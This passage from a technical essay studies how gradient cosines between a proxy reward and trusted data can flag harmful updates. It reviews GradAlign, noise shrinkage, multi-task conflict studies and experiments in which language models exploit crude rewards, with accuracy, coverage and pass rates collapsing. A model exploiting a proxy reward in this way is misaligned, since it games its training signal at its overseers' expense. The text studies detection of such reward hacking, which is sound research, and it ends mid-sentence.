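This use of gradients comes from work on auxiliary tasks, which a network learns only because they might help with its main task. In *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) wanted to detect when an auxiliary task stops helping. A proxy reward is like an auxiliary task, and the intended objective is like the main task, since only performance on the intended objective counts.

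Let G be the gradient of the main loss and V that of the auxiliary loss. The rule is to step against G + V when the cosine between G and V is positive and against G alone when it is negative. In the paper's one-parameter example, the main loss is (θ − 10)² and the auxiliary loss is θ². At θ = −20, both losses fall as θ rises, so the auxiliary gradient speeds up learning. At θ = 5, raising θ lowers the main loss but increases the auxiliary loss, so the rule drops the auxiliary gradient.

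The convergence guarantee follows from one inner product. If w is the weight on V, the inner product of the combined direction with G is

⟨G + wV, G⟩ = ‖G‖² + w⟨V, G⟩

The rule sets w to zero whenever ⟨V, G⟩ is negative, so the sum is never less than ‖G‖² and is zero only where G is zero. With small enough steps, the main loss keeps falling and training converges to a critical point of that loss, where its gradient is zero. The proof puts no condition on V, which need not be the gradient of any function.

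Du and colleagues state that the guarantee does not cover speed, and they construct a case where the auxiliary gradient slows training by leading the model onto a flat stretch of the main loss. The guarantee also depends on an exact G and on including G in every step. A trainer who uses G only to veto proxy steps still prevents first-order harm, but training can stop far from any critical point, because once a step is blocked, the parameters stay where they are and the conflict remains.

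Their experiments show that the cosine rule can help but is sensitive to noise. In small grid worlds, a student learned from rewards and from a teacher trained before the experimenters removed a larger reward from the world. After 10,000 steps, the student scored 3 points with the cosine rule, 1 when it always added the teacher's gradient, and slightly above 1 when it learned from rewards alone. When the teacher was perfect for the student's task, the rule did worse than always adding the gradient, because noise made helpful gradients look like conflicting ones. In an image-classification test, the rule took about 15,000 steps to block an unhelpful task.

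### GradAlign: choosing problems by their gradients

Yang and colleagues apply the same comparison to reinforcement learning for language models, but they use it to choose training problems instead of judging whole updates. Their method repeats the following steps, usually after every ten training updates:

1. The current model answers each problem in a small trusted validation set several times. A policy gradient for each problem, averaged over the set, gives the reference gradient.
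2. The model also answers each problem in a large pool of candidates, and each candidate gets its own policy gradient.
3. The algorithm ranks the candidates by the cosine between their gradients and the reference gradient.
4. It keeps the top quarter, or the top twentieth in one experiment, and trains on those problems with the usual reward.

Fresh rollouts in every round keep the reference gradient up to date as the model changes.

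The main test of bad rewards used a model with eight billion parameters and mathematics problems. For half of the problems, the experimenters replaced the reward with a coin flip. They compared GradAlign with random selection, a filter that gives priority to problems the model solves about half the time, and LearnAlign, which compares gradients within the training set and uses no trusted data.

| Selection method | Average test score | Corrupted share at the start | Corrupted share after 100 steps |
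|---|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | 44.4 | 17.8% | 29.9% |
| LearnAlign | 39.1 | 33.5% | 47.5% |
| Random | 37.2 | 50% | 50% |
| Half-solved problems | 15.2 | 81.8% | 87.1% |

The difficulty filter failed because coin-flip rewards made the model appear to solve every corrupted problem about half the time. GradAlign rejected most of the corrupted problems, though less reliably as training went on.

Coin-flip rewards are a mild kind of bad reward. They do not depend on the output, so their policy gradient averages to zero. GradAlign therefore had to separate gradients that agree with the reference from gradients with no consistent direction. A reward that the model can exploit produces a consistent gradient towards the exploit, and this experiment does not test whether the reference gradient would oppose that direction.

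Yang and colleagues estimate that the method adds roughly 65 per cent to the compute of training. That figure includes generating the rollouts for selection but not those for training; with both included it would be about 52 per cent. Nearly all of the extra compute goes to the candidates. The standard setting uses 5,120 candidates with 16 rollouts each, and the algorithm trains on 1,280 of them with 128 rollouts each. The reference gradient uses at most 200 problems with 16 rollouts each, about 2 per cent of the number of training rollouts. A trainer who already has the proxy gradient and only wants to compare it with a reference gradient of this size would need extra compute only for the reference gradient.

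A reference gradient is safer without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, particularly when a reward model supplies graded scores. Yang and colleagues prove that for right-or-wrong rewards the division leaves the expected direction on each problem unchanged, but they also give an example with rewards of 0, 1 and 3 where it turns that direction by about 11 degrees. Even with right-or-wrong rewards, the division changes how much each problem counts in the average over the validation set.

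### How sampling noise shrinks a cosine

Two random directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Du and colleagues considered whether measured cosines would therefore always be near zero, and replied that the noise cancels if two gradients share a true direction. The noise does cancel in the inner product, but it also makes both gradients longer. Because the cosine divides by their lengths, noise still shrinks it toward zero.

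Write each measured gradient as the true gradient plus an error, and let n be the noise-to-signal ratio, the average squared length of the error divided by the squared length of the true gradient. If the two errors are independent of each other, they add nothing to the inner product on average. The squared length of each gradient, however, grows by a factor of 1 + n. Hence

measured cosine ≈ true cosine / (√(1 + n_P) × √(1 + n_I))

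where n_P belongs to the proxy gradient and n_I to the reference gradient. Ji (2026), in *When Does Training on Downscaled Images Yield the Same Gradients?*, derives this formula for an image generator, and nothing in the derivation is specific to images. If the noise power is nine times the signal power in both gradients, each square root is √10, and the measured cosine is a tenth of the true one.

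| Noise-to-signal ratio, proxy gradient | Noise-to-signal ratio, reference gradient | Measured cosine when the true one is −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.25 |
| 9 | 9 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 99 | −0.035 |
| 99 | 99 | −0.005 |

The fourth row is the likely case for a trainer with plenty of proxy rewards and little trusted data. More proxy rollouts would barely help there, since even a perfect proxy gradient would only bring the measured cosine to −0.05.

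Noise-to-signal ratios of this size do occur in simulated control tasks. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) measured policy gradients in such tasks against a reference computed from about two million rollouts. For a simulated running robot, the noise scale of the GRPO gradient rose from 144 when a rollout lasted five actions to 4,032 when it lasted 200. A batch's noise-to-signal ratio is the noise scale divided by the number of rollouts, so a batch of 448 of the longer rollouts has a ratio of 9. The shrinkage formula predicted the cosines measured at smaller batch sizes with a median error of 0.003 for the robot and 0.015 for a simpler pendulum task. Wei and colleagues did not measure noise scales for language models, but they prove an upper bound on the noise scale that grows in proportion to the number of actions when the total reward is bounded, so agent tasks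 with many actions may need very large batches.

Independent noise shrinks the average measurement without changing its sign, which fits Du and colleagues' finding that using only the sign is more robust. A single measurement can still have the wrong sign, and how often this happens depends on how many directions the noise is spread over. Suppose the noise is spread evenly over 400 directions in a model with far more parameters. A cosine that averages −0.05 then varies by about 0.05 between measurements, and about one measurement in six is positive.

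Yang and colleagues checked repeatability by computing the same cosines twice with different random seeds. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.30 with 32 rollouts per problem, 0.49 with 128, and 0.79 with 512. Most of their experiments used only 16. That can be enough for ranking, because many individual errors average out over a selection of more than a thousand problems, but they don't average out when deciding whether to veto a single update.

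### Errors from shared rollouts

The shrinkage formula assumes that the two gradients have independent errors. That assumption fails in the design that uses the least compute, in which a trainer scores one batch of rollouts with both the proxy and the trusted scorer and computes both gradients from it. An unusual rollout then distorts both gradients, so their errors are correlated.

For a batch of B independent rollouts with fixed baselines, the average of the measured inner product is

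(1 − 1/B) ⟨g_P, g_I⟩ + (1/B) × average of A_P A_I ‖∇ log π‖²

Here A_P and A_I are a rollout's advantages under the two scores. The second term comes from multiplying each rollout's contribution to one gradient by its contribution to the other. This term is positive when the two scores agree on most outputs, as they normally do with a reasonable proxy. It can be large because single-rollout gradients have large norms compared with the norm of their average.

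Suppose the true cosine is −0.5 and both gradients have a noise-to-signal ratio of 9. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the measured cosine is (−0.5 + 0.8 × 9) / 10 = +0.67, so a strong conflict looks like strong agreement. Even a correlation of 0.06 would make the measured cosine positive.

The remedy is to use separate rollouts for each gradient. *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (2025) describes the same requirement, under the name double sampling, for any product of two averages. When a trainer tests the actual parameter update, as the previous section recommended, only the reference gradient needs new rollouts, because the noise in the update also moves the model and is therefore part of what the trainer wants to judge.

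The separate rollouts used for the proxy and reference gradients should come from the same kinds of prompts. In *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning*, Zhang and Cheng (2026) trained networks to predict properties of molecules and tested whether the cosine between two tasks' gradients matched the correlation between the two properties. On one dataset, the two measures had a correlation of 0.94 when both tasks used the same molecules. The match weakened as they artificially reduced the overlap, and below 30 per cent overlap it was indistinguishable from noise. Two large random samples from one source give nearly the same average gradient even if they share no examples, so Zhang and Cheng go too far in concluding that gradients from disjoint examples carry no information about how tasks relate. They also attribute half of the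 decline to instability in the correlations they used as the standard. Their warning does apply when the two sets of examples differ in kind. If the proxy gradient comes from programming prompts and the reference gradient from safety questions, a negative cosine may reflect the difference in subject. Randomly splitting one pool of prompts avoids this problem, as well as the shared errors that come from using the same rollouts for both gradients.

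### What repetition can repair

Repeated batches let a trainer measure the shrinkage and correct for it. Ji computes each gradient twice from independent draws and takes the cosine between the two copies, called the self-cosine. It would be 1 for a noiseless gradient and is about 0.1 for a gradient with a noise-to-signal ratio of 9. The corrected cosine is the measured cosine between the two different gradients divided by the square root of the product of their self-cosines. In the running example this is −0.05 / √(0.1 × 0.1) = −0.5, the true value. In Ji's data, an apparent mismatch between full-size and reduced images was 0.100 with four draws, 0.035 with eight and −0.016 with sixteen, so most of it was noise. The correction becomes unstable when the self-cosines are close to zero, because it then divides one small, uncertain number by another.

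Averaging gradients before taking their cosine also measures a conflict more accurately than averaging cosines. Suppose 16 independent pairs of batches give cosines with a mean near −0.05 and a spread of 0.05. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the mean is about ±0.025, which is narrow enough to establish a conflict, but the mean badly understates its size. Averaging the 16 gradients on each side first lowers the noise-to-signal ratio from 9 to about 0.56 and gives a cosine of about −0.32. These gradients must all be computed at the same parameters, so the trainer has to either pause training or accept some error from parameter changes between batches. In their Atari experiments, Du and colleagues used a moving average of cosines with a weight of 0.001 on each new measurement. This smooths the noise but responds to a new conflict only after hundreds of steps.

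A confidence interval should come from resampling whole prompts, because rollouts on the same prompt share a baseline and are not independent. An interval that includes zero does not show that a step is safe. Ji sets the largest acceptable mismatch in advance and declares a case safe only if the upper confidence limit is below it. If the interval is too wide to decide, Ji classifies the result as underpowered. A veto could use the same standard and report "no conflict" only when the data rules out a conflict large enough to matter.

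More samples reduce noise but do not correct a reference gradient that points in the wrong direction. Wei and colleagues describe this as a ceiling on alignment. If a flawed scorer gives a reference gradient at 60 degrees to the intended one, larger batches only estimate that wrong direction more precisely. A proxy gradient at 60 degrees to the reference could then be anywhere from 0 to 120 degrees from the intended gradient, so a step along it could harm the intended objective even though its cosine with the reference is 0.5.

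### Trusted data that does not separate the two objectives

Perfectly accurate labels can also give a misleading reference gradient. If the proxy scores every output in the trusted data as the intended objective does, the advantages are the same, and so are the two gradients computed from that data. Their cosine is 1, however badly the proxy fails on other data.

Comparing the reference gradient with the proxy gradient from the real training prompts doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one direction in parameter space makes the model better at solving tasks and another, at right angles to it, makes an exploit more common. On the training prompts, the proxy gradient is (1, 3) and the intended gradient is (1, −1). Their inner product is −2, so a step along the proxy gradient is harmful. The trusted prompts offer no chance to use the exploit, so their reference gradient is (1, 0). Its inner product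 with the proxy gradient is +1 and the cosine is +0.32. The measurement has the wrong sign even though it contains no noise and every trusted label is correct.

Moya and colleagues' digit task could produce this failure. If none of the trusted prompts contained the misleading hint, the model could not copy it, and the reference gradient might do little or nothing to discourage copying. The same limit applies to brevity in Chen and colleagues' summary data. Quality and brevity conflict only in the pairs where annotators preferred the longer summary, so a trainer who happened to collect only the other pairs would find perfect agreement between the two objectives.

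Choosing the right prompts is not enough if the model's outputs do not yet include the exploit. Even a sample of 200 rollouts has a 13 per cent chance of missing the 1 per cent exploit from the previous section, and a reference gradient computed from such a sample contains no direct evidence against the exploit. Moya and colleagues' formal guarantee requires the audited answers to include every accepted error that the model might produce during the period covered. They add that partial coverage can be enough if the correction still points against the errors as a whole, as it did when they audited a random quarter of the accepted answers. In that experiment, the errors were common from the start and nearly all of one kind.

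A trainer can check for this problem before computing any gradient by also scoring the trusted data with the proxy and counting the disagreements. If there are none, the cosine cannot reveal a conflict. To create disagreements, someone has to search for bad outputs that the proxy scores highly, or write them by hand, and this covers only the exploits that people have already thought of.

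## How often gradients conflict in multi-task learning, and whether it matters

Most of the difficulties so far came from having no direct access to the intended gradient. Multi-task researchers have labelled data for every task, so they can compute all the gradients, count the conflicts, and compare the resulting models. Runs with more conflict generally do not produce worse models, though some of the reasons apply only to multi-task training.

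### Counting conflicts

Researchers usually compare the gradients of two tasks at the same training step and record a conflict if their cosine is negative. The conflict rate is the share of comparisons with a negative cosine, but researchers differ in which comparisons they include. *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations* (2026) computes the rate for one pair of tasks over all recorded steps. Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023), in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, pool all pairs of tasks over an epoch (one pass through the training data). *PiKE* (2025) compares each task's gradient with the sum of all the task gradients.

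The comparison with the sum is much stricter. Joint training steps along the sum, and with two tasks the inner product of the first gradient with the sum is

⟨g₁, g₁ + g₂⟩ = ‖g₁‖² + ⟨g₁, g₂⟩

The dot product of g₁ with the sum g₁ + g₂ is negative only if the cosine between g₁ and g₂ is below −‖g₁‖/‖g₂‖. If g₂ is four times as long as g₁, a cosine below −0.25 is enough. If they have equal length, the dot product can't be negative, because a cosine can't be below −1. Counting the steps where a task's gradient conflicts with the sum therefore identifies those that harm a task to first order. Counting the steps where the two task gradients conflict with each other also includes steps on which both tasks improve, but more slowly than they would alone.

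Batch noise also affects how often gradients appear to conflict. When two true gradients are almost perpendicular, noise determines the sign of the measured cosine, and about half of the measurements are negative. A conflict rate of 40 per cent therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the tasks oppose each other. Royer and colleagues found that the rate depends heavily on training settings. On Taskonomy, a large set of indoor scenes, changing the learning rate produced at least nine times as much variance in the conflict rate as changing the model size. On DomainNet, which contains the same kinds of object in six visual styles, batch size and learning rate each mattered at least twice as much as model size. Conflict rates are therefore hard to compare across studies, and a trainer needs a baseline from the same run, such as the conflict rate between two batches of a single task.

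### What rates researchers have found

The most complete figures come from Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Gradient Conflict Mitigation in Multi-Task Learning*. They trained SAM, a large pre-trained image-segmentation network, on the indoor photographs of NYUv2 to do three tasks: label each pixel, estimate its depth, and estimate which way the surface there faces. They compared a plain average of the task losses with six methods that adjust or reweight the task gradients, then repeated all seven runs with sparse training, which updates only a chosen subset of the shared parameters. The results below are relative to training a separate network for each task.

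| Method | Conflict rate | Result | Conflict rate, sparse | Result, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 31.9% | −6.8% | 26.3% | −5.3% |
| IMTL-G | 32.2% | +1.5% | 28.5% | +2.0% |
| GradDrop | 33.6% | −5.3% | 31.0% | −4.3% |
| PCGrad | 33.7% | −4.6% | 30.3% | −3.7% |
| CAGrad | 34.3% | +1.8% | 31.5% | +2.4% |
| NashMTL | 36.7% | +1.3% | 35.5% | +2.4% |
| MGDA | 40.4% | −9.2% | 40.1% | −7.8% |

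All six methods raised the conflict rate, because they alter conflicting updates after they arise but don't prevent new ones. Five of the six still beat the plain average. Across the seven runs without sparse training, the rank correlation between the conflict rate and the drop in performance is about 0.04.

Sparse training lowered the conflict rate and improved the result in every row. Zhang and colleagues credit the improvement to reduced conflict, but their figures don't support this very well. With the plain average, sparse training cut the rate by 5.6 percentage points and improved the result by 1.4 points. With MGDA, it cut the rate by only 0.4 percentage points and still improved the result by 1.4 points. Updating fewer parameters also reduces overfitting, which may account for much of the gain.

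Conflict rates also change during training, though not always in the same direction. In SAM the rate was higher in the second half of training, at 35.9 per cent with the plain average. *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?* (Mueller, Andrews and Dredze, 2022) reports that cosines between language tasks started out noisy, declined and then settled. In *TRINITY* (2026), a study of video highlights, the cosines between three losses were negative early on and then stayed near zero, with or without a conflict-reducing method.

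Gradient conflict should increase as joint training approaches the best available compromise between two tasks, so a late rise doesn't necessarily mean that training is going wrong. At the minimum of the sum of two losses, the two gradients add up to zero, so they point in exactly opposite directions unless both are zero. Royer and colleagues observed this rise on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with 40 attributes to recognise, where conflicts became more common towards the end of training while the loss steadily fell.

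For language models, *PiKE* reports that conflict is common in small models and rare in large-scale training, where task gradients are aligned or close to perpendicular. Conflict appears rare partly because it is measured between each task's gradient and the sum of all the tasks' gradients. Studies disagree on whether model size itself matters. Zhang and colleagues found more conflict in larger versions of the Swin image model, while Royer and colleagues found that size made little difference.

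### The case that conflict does damage

Yu and colleagues argued that conflict between gradients does damage when it coincides with two other conditions, but not on its own. They called the combination the "tragic triad". One of the other conditions is that one gradient is much longer than the other, so it dominates the sum. The other is that the combined loss curves sharply upwards along the update, so the gradients are a poor guide to how the step affects each task.

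They proved that under such conditions, one update with the conflicting parts removed leaves the combined loss no higher than a plain update does. The required cosine depends on the gradients' relative lengths. If one gradient is ten times as long as the other, a cosine of −0.2 is enough, but if the lengths are equal, the gradients must be exactly opposed. The theorem also needs a large learning rate. If the curvature along the step is constant and equal to the theorem's assumed lower bound ℓ, the theorem applies only at learning rates of 2/ℓ or higher, where the plain update no longer lowers the combined loss. These conditions are sufficient and not necessary, so removing the conflicting parts may also help with smaller steps, but the proof covers only steps that overshoot.

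The evidence from a real network was limited. Yu and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm on two tasks, reaching for a target and pressing a button, and examined the first 100 iterations. Curvature was high throughout. Most conflicting steps had the required combination of gradient angle and unequal gradient lengths until the network began to learn the second task, after which the combination became less common. This fits their account, but the pattern could also arise because a task's gradient is short until the task has earned some reward.

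### Tests against a plain sum

If conflict were a main cause of poor multi-task results, methods that remove it should beat a plain sum of the losses. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) tested this on three image benchmarks and on Meta-World, a collection of robot-manipulation tasks, and found that no specialised method consistently did better. Yu and colleagues had reported that PCGrad, their projection method, solved all ten tasks in one Meta-World set, while a policy trained without it failed to learn half of them. Kurin and colleagues closed that gap with a larger store of past experience, a penalty on large parameters and a different way of normalising rewards. The specialised methods also required more computation. On CelebA, an epoch took about 35 times as long with PCGrad as with the plain sum.

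Kurin and colleagues suggest that the specialised methods work partly as regularisers, meaning that they limit overfitting. With all other regularisation removed on CelebA, these methods delayed overfitting much as a penalty on large parameters does, and the plain sum matched them if training stopped earlier. Kurin and colleagues also tested the role of conflict more directly with GradDrop, which discards parts of the task gradients according to how their signs disagree. A version that discarded parts at random gave nearly the same results.

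Royer and colleagues found that very high conflict rates usually went with poor models, for example early in training, but below that level the rate did not track performance. Larger models gained more from joint training than smaller ones, yet had almost the same conflict rates. On DomainNet, searching for good task weights, which could change during training, worked better than correcting gradients at every step. A small network reached 48.0 per cent average accuracy with tuned weights, 46.8 per cent with equal weights and 42.8 per cent with PCGrad, though Royer and colleagues note that PCGrad was not designed for this kind of data. On CelebA, the best and worst methods in their main comparison were less than 0.2 points apart for each of the two networks.

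### Training loss and performance on new data

Two papers by Mueller and co-authors suggest that gradient conflict matters mainly for how well a model fits its training data, and less for how well it performs on new data. In the 2022 experiments, they trained the language model T5 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. A model that wasn't told which task it was doing showed slightly less directional conflict late in training than one given a fixed label for each task, but it scored lower on all nine measures. Models given varied natural-language prompts had gradients of more similar length and also scored lower on all nine.

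Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, deliberately varied the amount of conflict by training each of three target tasks from CIFAR-100, a collection of small images, alongside many random sets of other tasks. When gradients conflicted more, they were also less consistent across examples, and the loss surface was sharper, meaning that small changes to the parameters raised the loss more. But the amount of conflict was almost unrelated to accuracy on test images. When the target task was recognising kinds of fish, test accuracy was highest with the companion tasks whose gradients agreed with it least.

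A simpler experiment in the same paper helps explain this. The target task was to classify pictures of clothing, and the companion task used either more pictures of the same kind or pictures with scrambled labels. The extra pictures improved test accuracy on the target task, and the scrambled labels reduced it. This difference was already visible when the training loss was more than a thousand times its final value, and it appeared even between models with the same training loss. The scrambled labels therefore reduced test accuracy without preventing the network from fitting the target task. Results in the 2024 paper also qualify the regularisation account. Specialised methods did stop learning early on several tasks, but those were not reliably the tasks that improved.

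### Studies from 2025 and 2026

More recent work mostly confirms these doubts. *Revisit the Imbalance Optimization in Multi-task Learning* (2025) finds that task gradients tend to be perpendicular, and suggests that what matters is whether the combined update is about equally aligned with every task's gradient. In *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025), joint training made predictions of an alloy's hardness worse, especially when data on another property, electrical resistivity, outnumbered the hardness data by 31 to 1. The cosine between the two tasks' gradients averaged −0.0002, with a spread of 0.028. The paper interprets this as a hint of slight conflict, but a value so close to zero is no evidence of conflict.

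Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?*. They trained 63 small transformers to draw a coloured grid from a description and to answer questions about such grids. The runs differed in how they combined the two tasks' gradients, in the mix of data and in the random seed. Conflict a quarter of the way through training hardly predicted the final score. For the overall measures of direction, no correlation was stronger than about 0.2, and the confidence intervals included zero. Conflict in one of the six transformer blocks had a correlation of −0.36 with the score, but this may be chance given how many measures they tried. The training loss at the same point predicted the score better, with a correlation of −0.42.

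The conflict rate can be misleading, as individual methods in that experiment show. The rate is the share of eight parameter groups with a negative gradient cosine. MGDA had the lowest rate, 21 per cent, but a poor joint score of 0.69. Removing conflicts in the style of PCGrad gave a rate of 64 per cent and the best score, 0.82. In the worst runs, the model never learned to draw, yet the rate was 39 per cent, slightly below the 42 per cent for plain training.

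Jiang and colleagues also tried reducing conflict by removing increasing fractions of the drawing gradient's component along the question-answering gradient. Full removal changed the score by −0.002, far less than the spread between seeds. But there was very little conflict to remove, since the average cosine between the two gradients was only 0.001 under plain training. The experiment is good evidence that weak conflict was harmless in these small models, but it doesn't show what strong conflict would do.

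The best recent defence of the measure is that it helps decide which tasks to train together. Zhang and Cheng report that gradient similarity predicts the benefit of joint training with a correlation of 0.71 when the tasks share enough examples, and that using it to group tasks improves the grouping by 3 to 4 per cent. On DomainNet, Royer and colleagues found that the quick line drawings stood out from the other five styles both in how often their gradients conflicted and in the results of joint training. Persistent gradient conflict between two tasks can therefore indicate that they are a poor match, even though removing the conflict at each step may not help.

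### What carries over to a proxy and its target

The doubts about conflict as a predictor do not directly apply to training on a proxy reward. In joint training, every task contributes to the update, so tasks with conflicting gradients can still both improve. In the earlier example, the proxy gradient is (3, 1) and the intended gradient is (−1, 2). If both were tasks, the joint update would be their sum, (2, 3). Its inner products with the two gradients are +9 and +4, so both objectives would rise. A trainer with access to only the proxy would step along (3, 1), and the intended objective would fall.

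Multi-task studies also mostly judge a model by its average performance across tasks, whereas a gain in proxy reward cannot make up for a loss on the intended objective. A trainer cannot dismiss conflict late in training as a sign of a good compromise either, because nothing in training on the proxy alone would stop it at one.

The warnings about measurement do carry over. Cosines near zero are normal, so a conflict rate is hard to interpret without a baseline. As the alloy experiment illustrates, a near-zero cosine does not show that training is harmless. The gap between training loss and performance on new data also matters, because a veto can overfit its trusted examples.

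If correcting proxy updates improves a model, the correction may have helped only by slowing training or adding noise, which is the problem Kurin and colleagues raised. Their random version of GradDrop suggests a control run that changes the proxy updates by the same amount but in directions chosen without the reference gradient. The trainer can then score both models on trusted data that neither run has used.

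## Conflict and decline in language-model alignment

Most multi-task experiments use supervised learning, where the model's outputs don't affect the training data. In reinforcement learning, a language model trains on its own outputs, and the rewards are often crude enough for it to exploit. Researchers have only recently looked for gradient conflict in this setting. In several of their experiments, performance on an objective declined badly even though they measured little or no conflict, so either the decline had another cause or the measurements missed the conflict.

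### Three rewards and a falling accuracy

Lu and Jiang ran the broadest tests, using nine open-weight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on two or three rewards at once. For mathematics they used MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and scored every response 0 or 1 on three rewards: accuracy, clarity and conciseness. Accuracy checks the final answer. Clarity requires a boxed answer and signs of step-by-step structure, such as two numbered items or two words like "first" and "then". Conciseness is 1 if the response is shorter than the average of all training responses so far. That average falls as responses get shorter, so each time it nears their current length, the model again has to shorten its responses to earn the reward.

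Lu and Jiang compared their own method, COVER, with nine existing ways of combining the rewards. Linear gives every reward the same fixed weight. Dynamic, Lagrangian, Tchebycheff and PAMA also combine the rewards into one score, but change the weights during training. MGDA, GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO come from multi-task learning and combine the objectives at the level of gradients.

They define interference as a drop in one objective from its peak that exceeds both its usual step-to-step noise and 15 per cent of its range, while at least one other objective improves. They set the 15 per cent threshold in a gap in their own results. Runs trained on accuracy alone lost at most 11 per cent of the accuracy range, while runs trained on all three rewards lost 23 to 45 per cent.

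The 30 runs on MATH-500 cover the ten methods on three small models. Nineteen runs met the definition, and accuracy declined in all of them. Eighteen of the 19 were on two versions of Qwen2.5, and the other was Linear on Qwen3. With GRPO's clipped updates, 21 of 30 runs met the definition, again almost all on Qwen2.5. Among the larger models, accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.51 on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 but rose from 0.31 to 0.80 on an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3.

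The definition only requires one objective to fall while another rises, so meeting it does not show that the other rewards caused the fall. A control run trained on accuracy alone helps test this. In that run, the smaller Qwen2.5 base model ended at an accuracy of 0.535, which was 0.059 below its peak. When trained on all three rewards with Linear, it ended at 0.359, which was 0.141 below its peak. The test set has only 100 problems, so a single evaluation has a standard error of about 0.05, and the highest of many evaluations tends to overstate the model's accuracy. Both runs share this bias, so comparing their declines helps guard against it.

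Lu and Jiang also trained the model on clarity alone, making clarity the proxy and accuracy the neglected objective. Accuracy first rose from 0.02 to a peak of about 0.48, perhaps because the clarity rule requires a boxed answer. It then fell to 0.13, while clarity ended at 0.95. This is the over-optimization curve from the background section, produced here by a rule simple enough to code in a few lines.

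It is unclear why the Qwen models differ. Lu and Jiang relate the difference to how steeply the combined score rises towards its maximum, but the quantities in their theorem take too much computation to calculate for a modern model. A simpler possible explanation is response length, because a model has little room to work out a competition problem in a very short response. The eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model shortened its responses from about 1,900 tokens to 650 and kept improving, while four other models of similar size ended at about 100 tokens and lost accuracy. When Linear did interfere on the small Qwen3, responses had shrunk to about 210 tokens.

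### Cosines that showed no conflict

Lu and Jiang computed the cosine between each pair of objectives' gradients throughout the training of three models. Because the cosines were mostly non-negative and drifted towards zero, Lu and Jiang concluded that the objectives were only weakly coupled.

Taken literally, these readings predict that accuracy should not have fallen. With equal weights, the update follows the sum of the three gradients, and its inner product with the accuracy gradient is

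⟨g_acc, g_acc + g_clar + g_conc⟩ = ‖g_acc‖² + ⟨g_acc, g_clar⟩ + ⟨g_acc, g_conc⟩

If neither of the last two terms is negative, accuracy cannot fall to first order. Either the cosines were wrong or something they leave out lowered accuracy.

Ordinary sampling noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since a real conflict would still appear as a run of small negative readings. Errors shared between the gradients are a better candidate. Lu and Jiang's gradient-based methods compute every objective's gradient from one set of rollouts, and if the reported cosines came from such gradients, they may carry the upward bias described earlier. Noise may also account for the drift towards zero. By the end of training with Linear, clarity was about 0.99, so nearly all rollouts on a prompt earned the same clarity reward, and the few exceptions determined what remained of the clarity gradient.

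Small effects can also accumulate. Under Linear, accuracy rose from 0.02 to about 0.50 in about 30 steps, or 0.016 a step, then fell by 0.14 over the remaining 285 or so, or 0.0005 a step. If the gradients and steps kept the same length, the cosine between the accuracy gradient and the update would need to be only a thirtieth as large during the fall as during the rise. A cosine of +0.3 during the rise would correspond to −0.01 during the fall, which would be indistinguishable from zero on noisy gradients. The cosine would still have to be negative, which the formula above rules out for a raw gradient step if the pairwise cosines are right. An optimizer that rescales the update could make it negative. Alternatively, curvature could lower accuracy slightly at every step even if the cosine were never negative.

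There is another possibility, which I find at least as likely.

Lu and Jiang computed the gradients on 300 training problems but measured the test scores on 100 held-out ones. With 32 problems in a batch, 315 steps go through the training set more than 30 times. A model that had partly memorised the training problems could shorten its answers to them without getting more wrong, so the gradients would show no conflict between accuracy and brevity. On new problems, the same shortening would lead to more wrong answers. Computing the accuracy gradient on held-out problems would test this explanation.

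### What the covariance signal caught and missed

The covariance law gives a second way to check for problems. For each prompt, Lu and Jiang recorded the covariance between each objective and the combined score, then averaged it over prompts and training steps. The table gives some of their results under Linear.

| Dataset and objective | Average covariance (hundredths) | Prompts with negative covariance | What happened to the objective |
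|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, helpfulness | +0.03 | 42% | Fell by 0.04 |
| XSum, coverage | +0.04 | 2% | Fell from 0.241 to 0.054 |
| MBPP, pass rate | +0.81 | 0% | Fell from 0.565 to 0.424 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness | −0.01 | 29% | Rose from 0.390 to 0.717 |
| GSM8K, accuracy | +1.44 | 0% | Rose from 0.080 to 0.848 |

IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, and its helpfulness reward is a word count capped at 150. Lu and Jiang treat this row as a success for the signal because helpfulness had by far the largest share of negative prompts and declined. The success is weak because the law concerns the average covariance, which was slightly positive and so predicted a slight rise. Noise around zero would also produce a share near one half, as seen here, and the fall of 0.04 is not much larger than the spread of 0.03 between seeds.

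The declines that the covariance failed to detect are much larger. On XSum, a set of news articles with one-sentence summaries, coverage is roughly the share of a reference summary's words that appear in the model's summary. A faithfulness reward measures the reverse, the share of the model's words that appear in the reference. Under this reward, the model's summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about four. Four well-chosen tokens can score highly on faithfulness while leaving out nearly everything, and coverage collapsed even though its covariance was negative on only 2 per cent of prompts. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19 and passed fewer tests, but the covariance showed no sign of a problem.

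Lu and Jiang attribute the wrong predictions to the law being local, since it describes one update rather than a whole run. That would explain errors in a measurement taken only at the start, but they averaged over the whole of training. If the law had held at every step, the changes would have added up to a rise in the MBPP pass rate, but the rate never exceeded its starting value.

The problem may lie more with the law's idealised update, which can only make some of the model's existing outputs more common. Among the programs that a model samples for one task, the shorter ones may well be correct more often, which gives a positive covariance between shortness and correctness. But a network trained on these programs can learn to write shorter programs in general, even for tasks that need longer ones.

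These experiments also differ from proxy training in a way that makes the covariance more positive. With weights λ, the covariance of objective m with the combined score is

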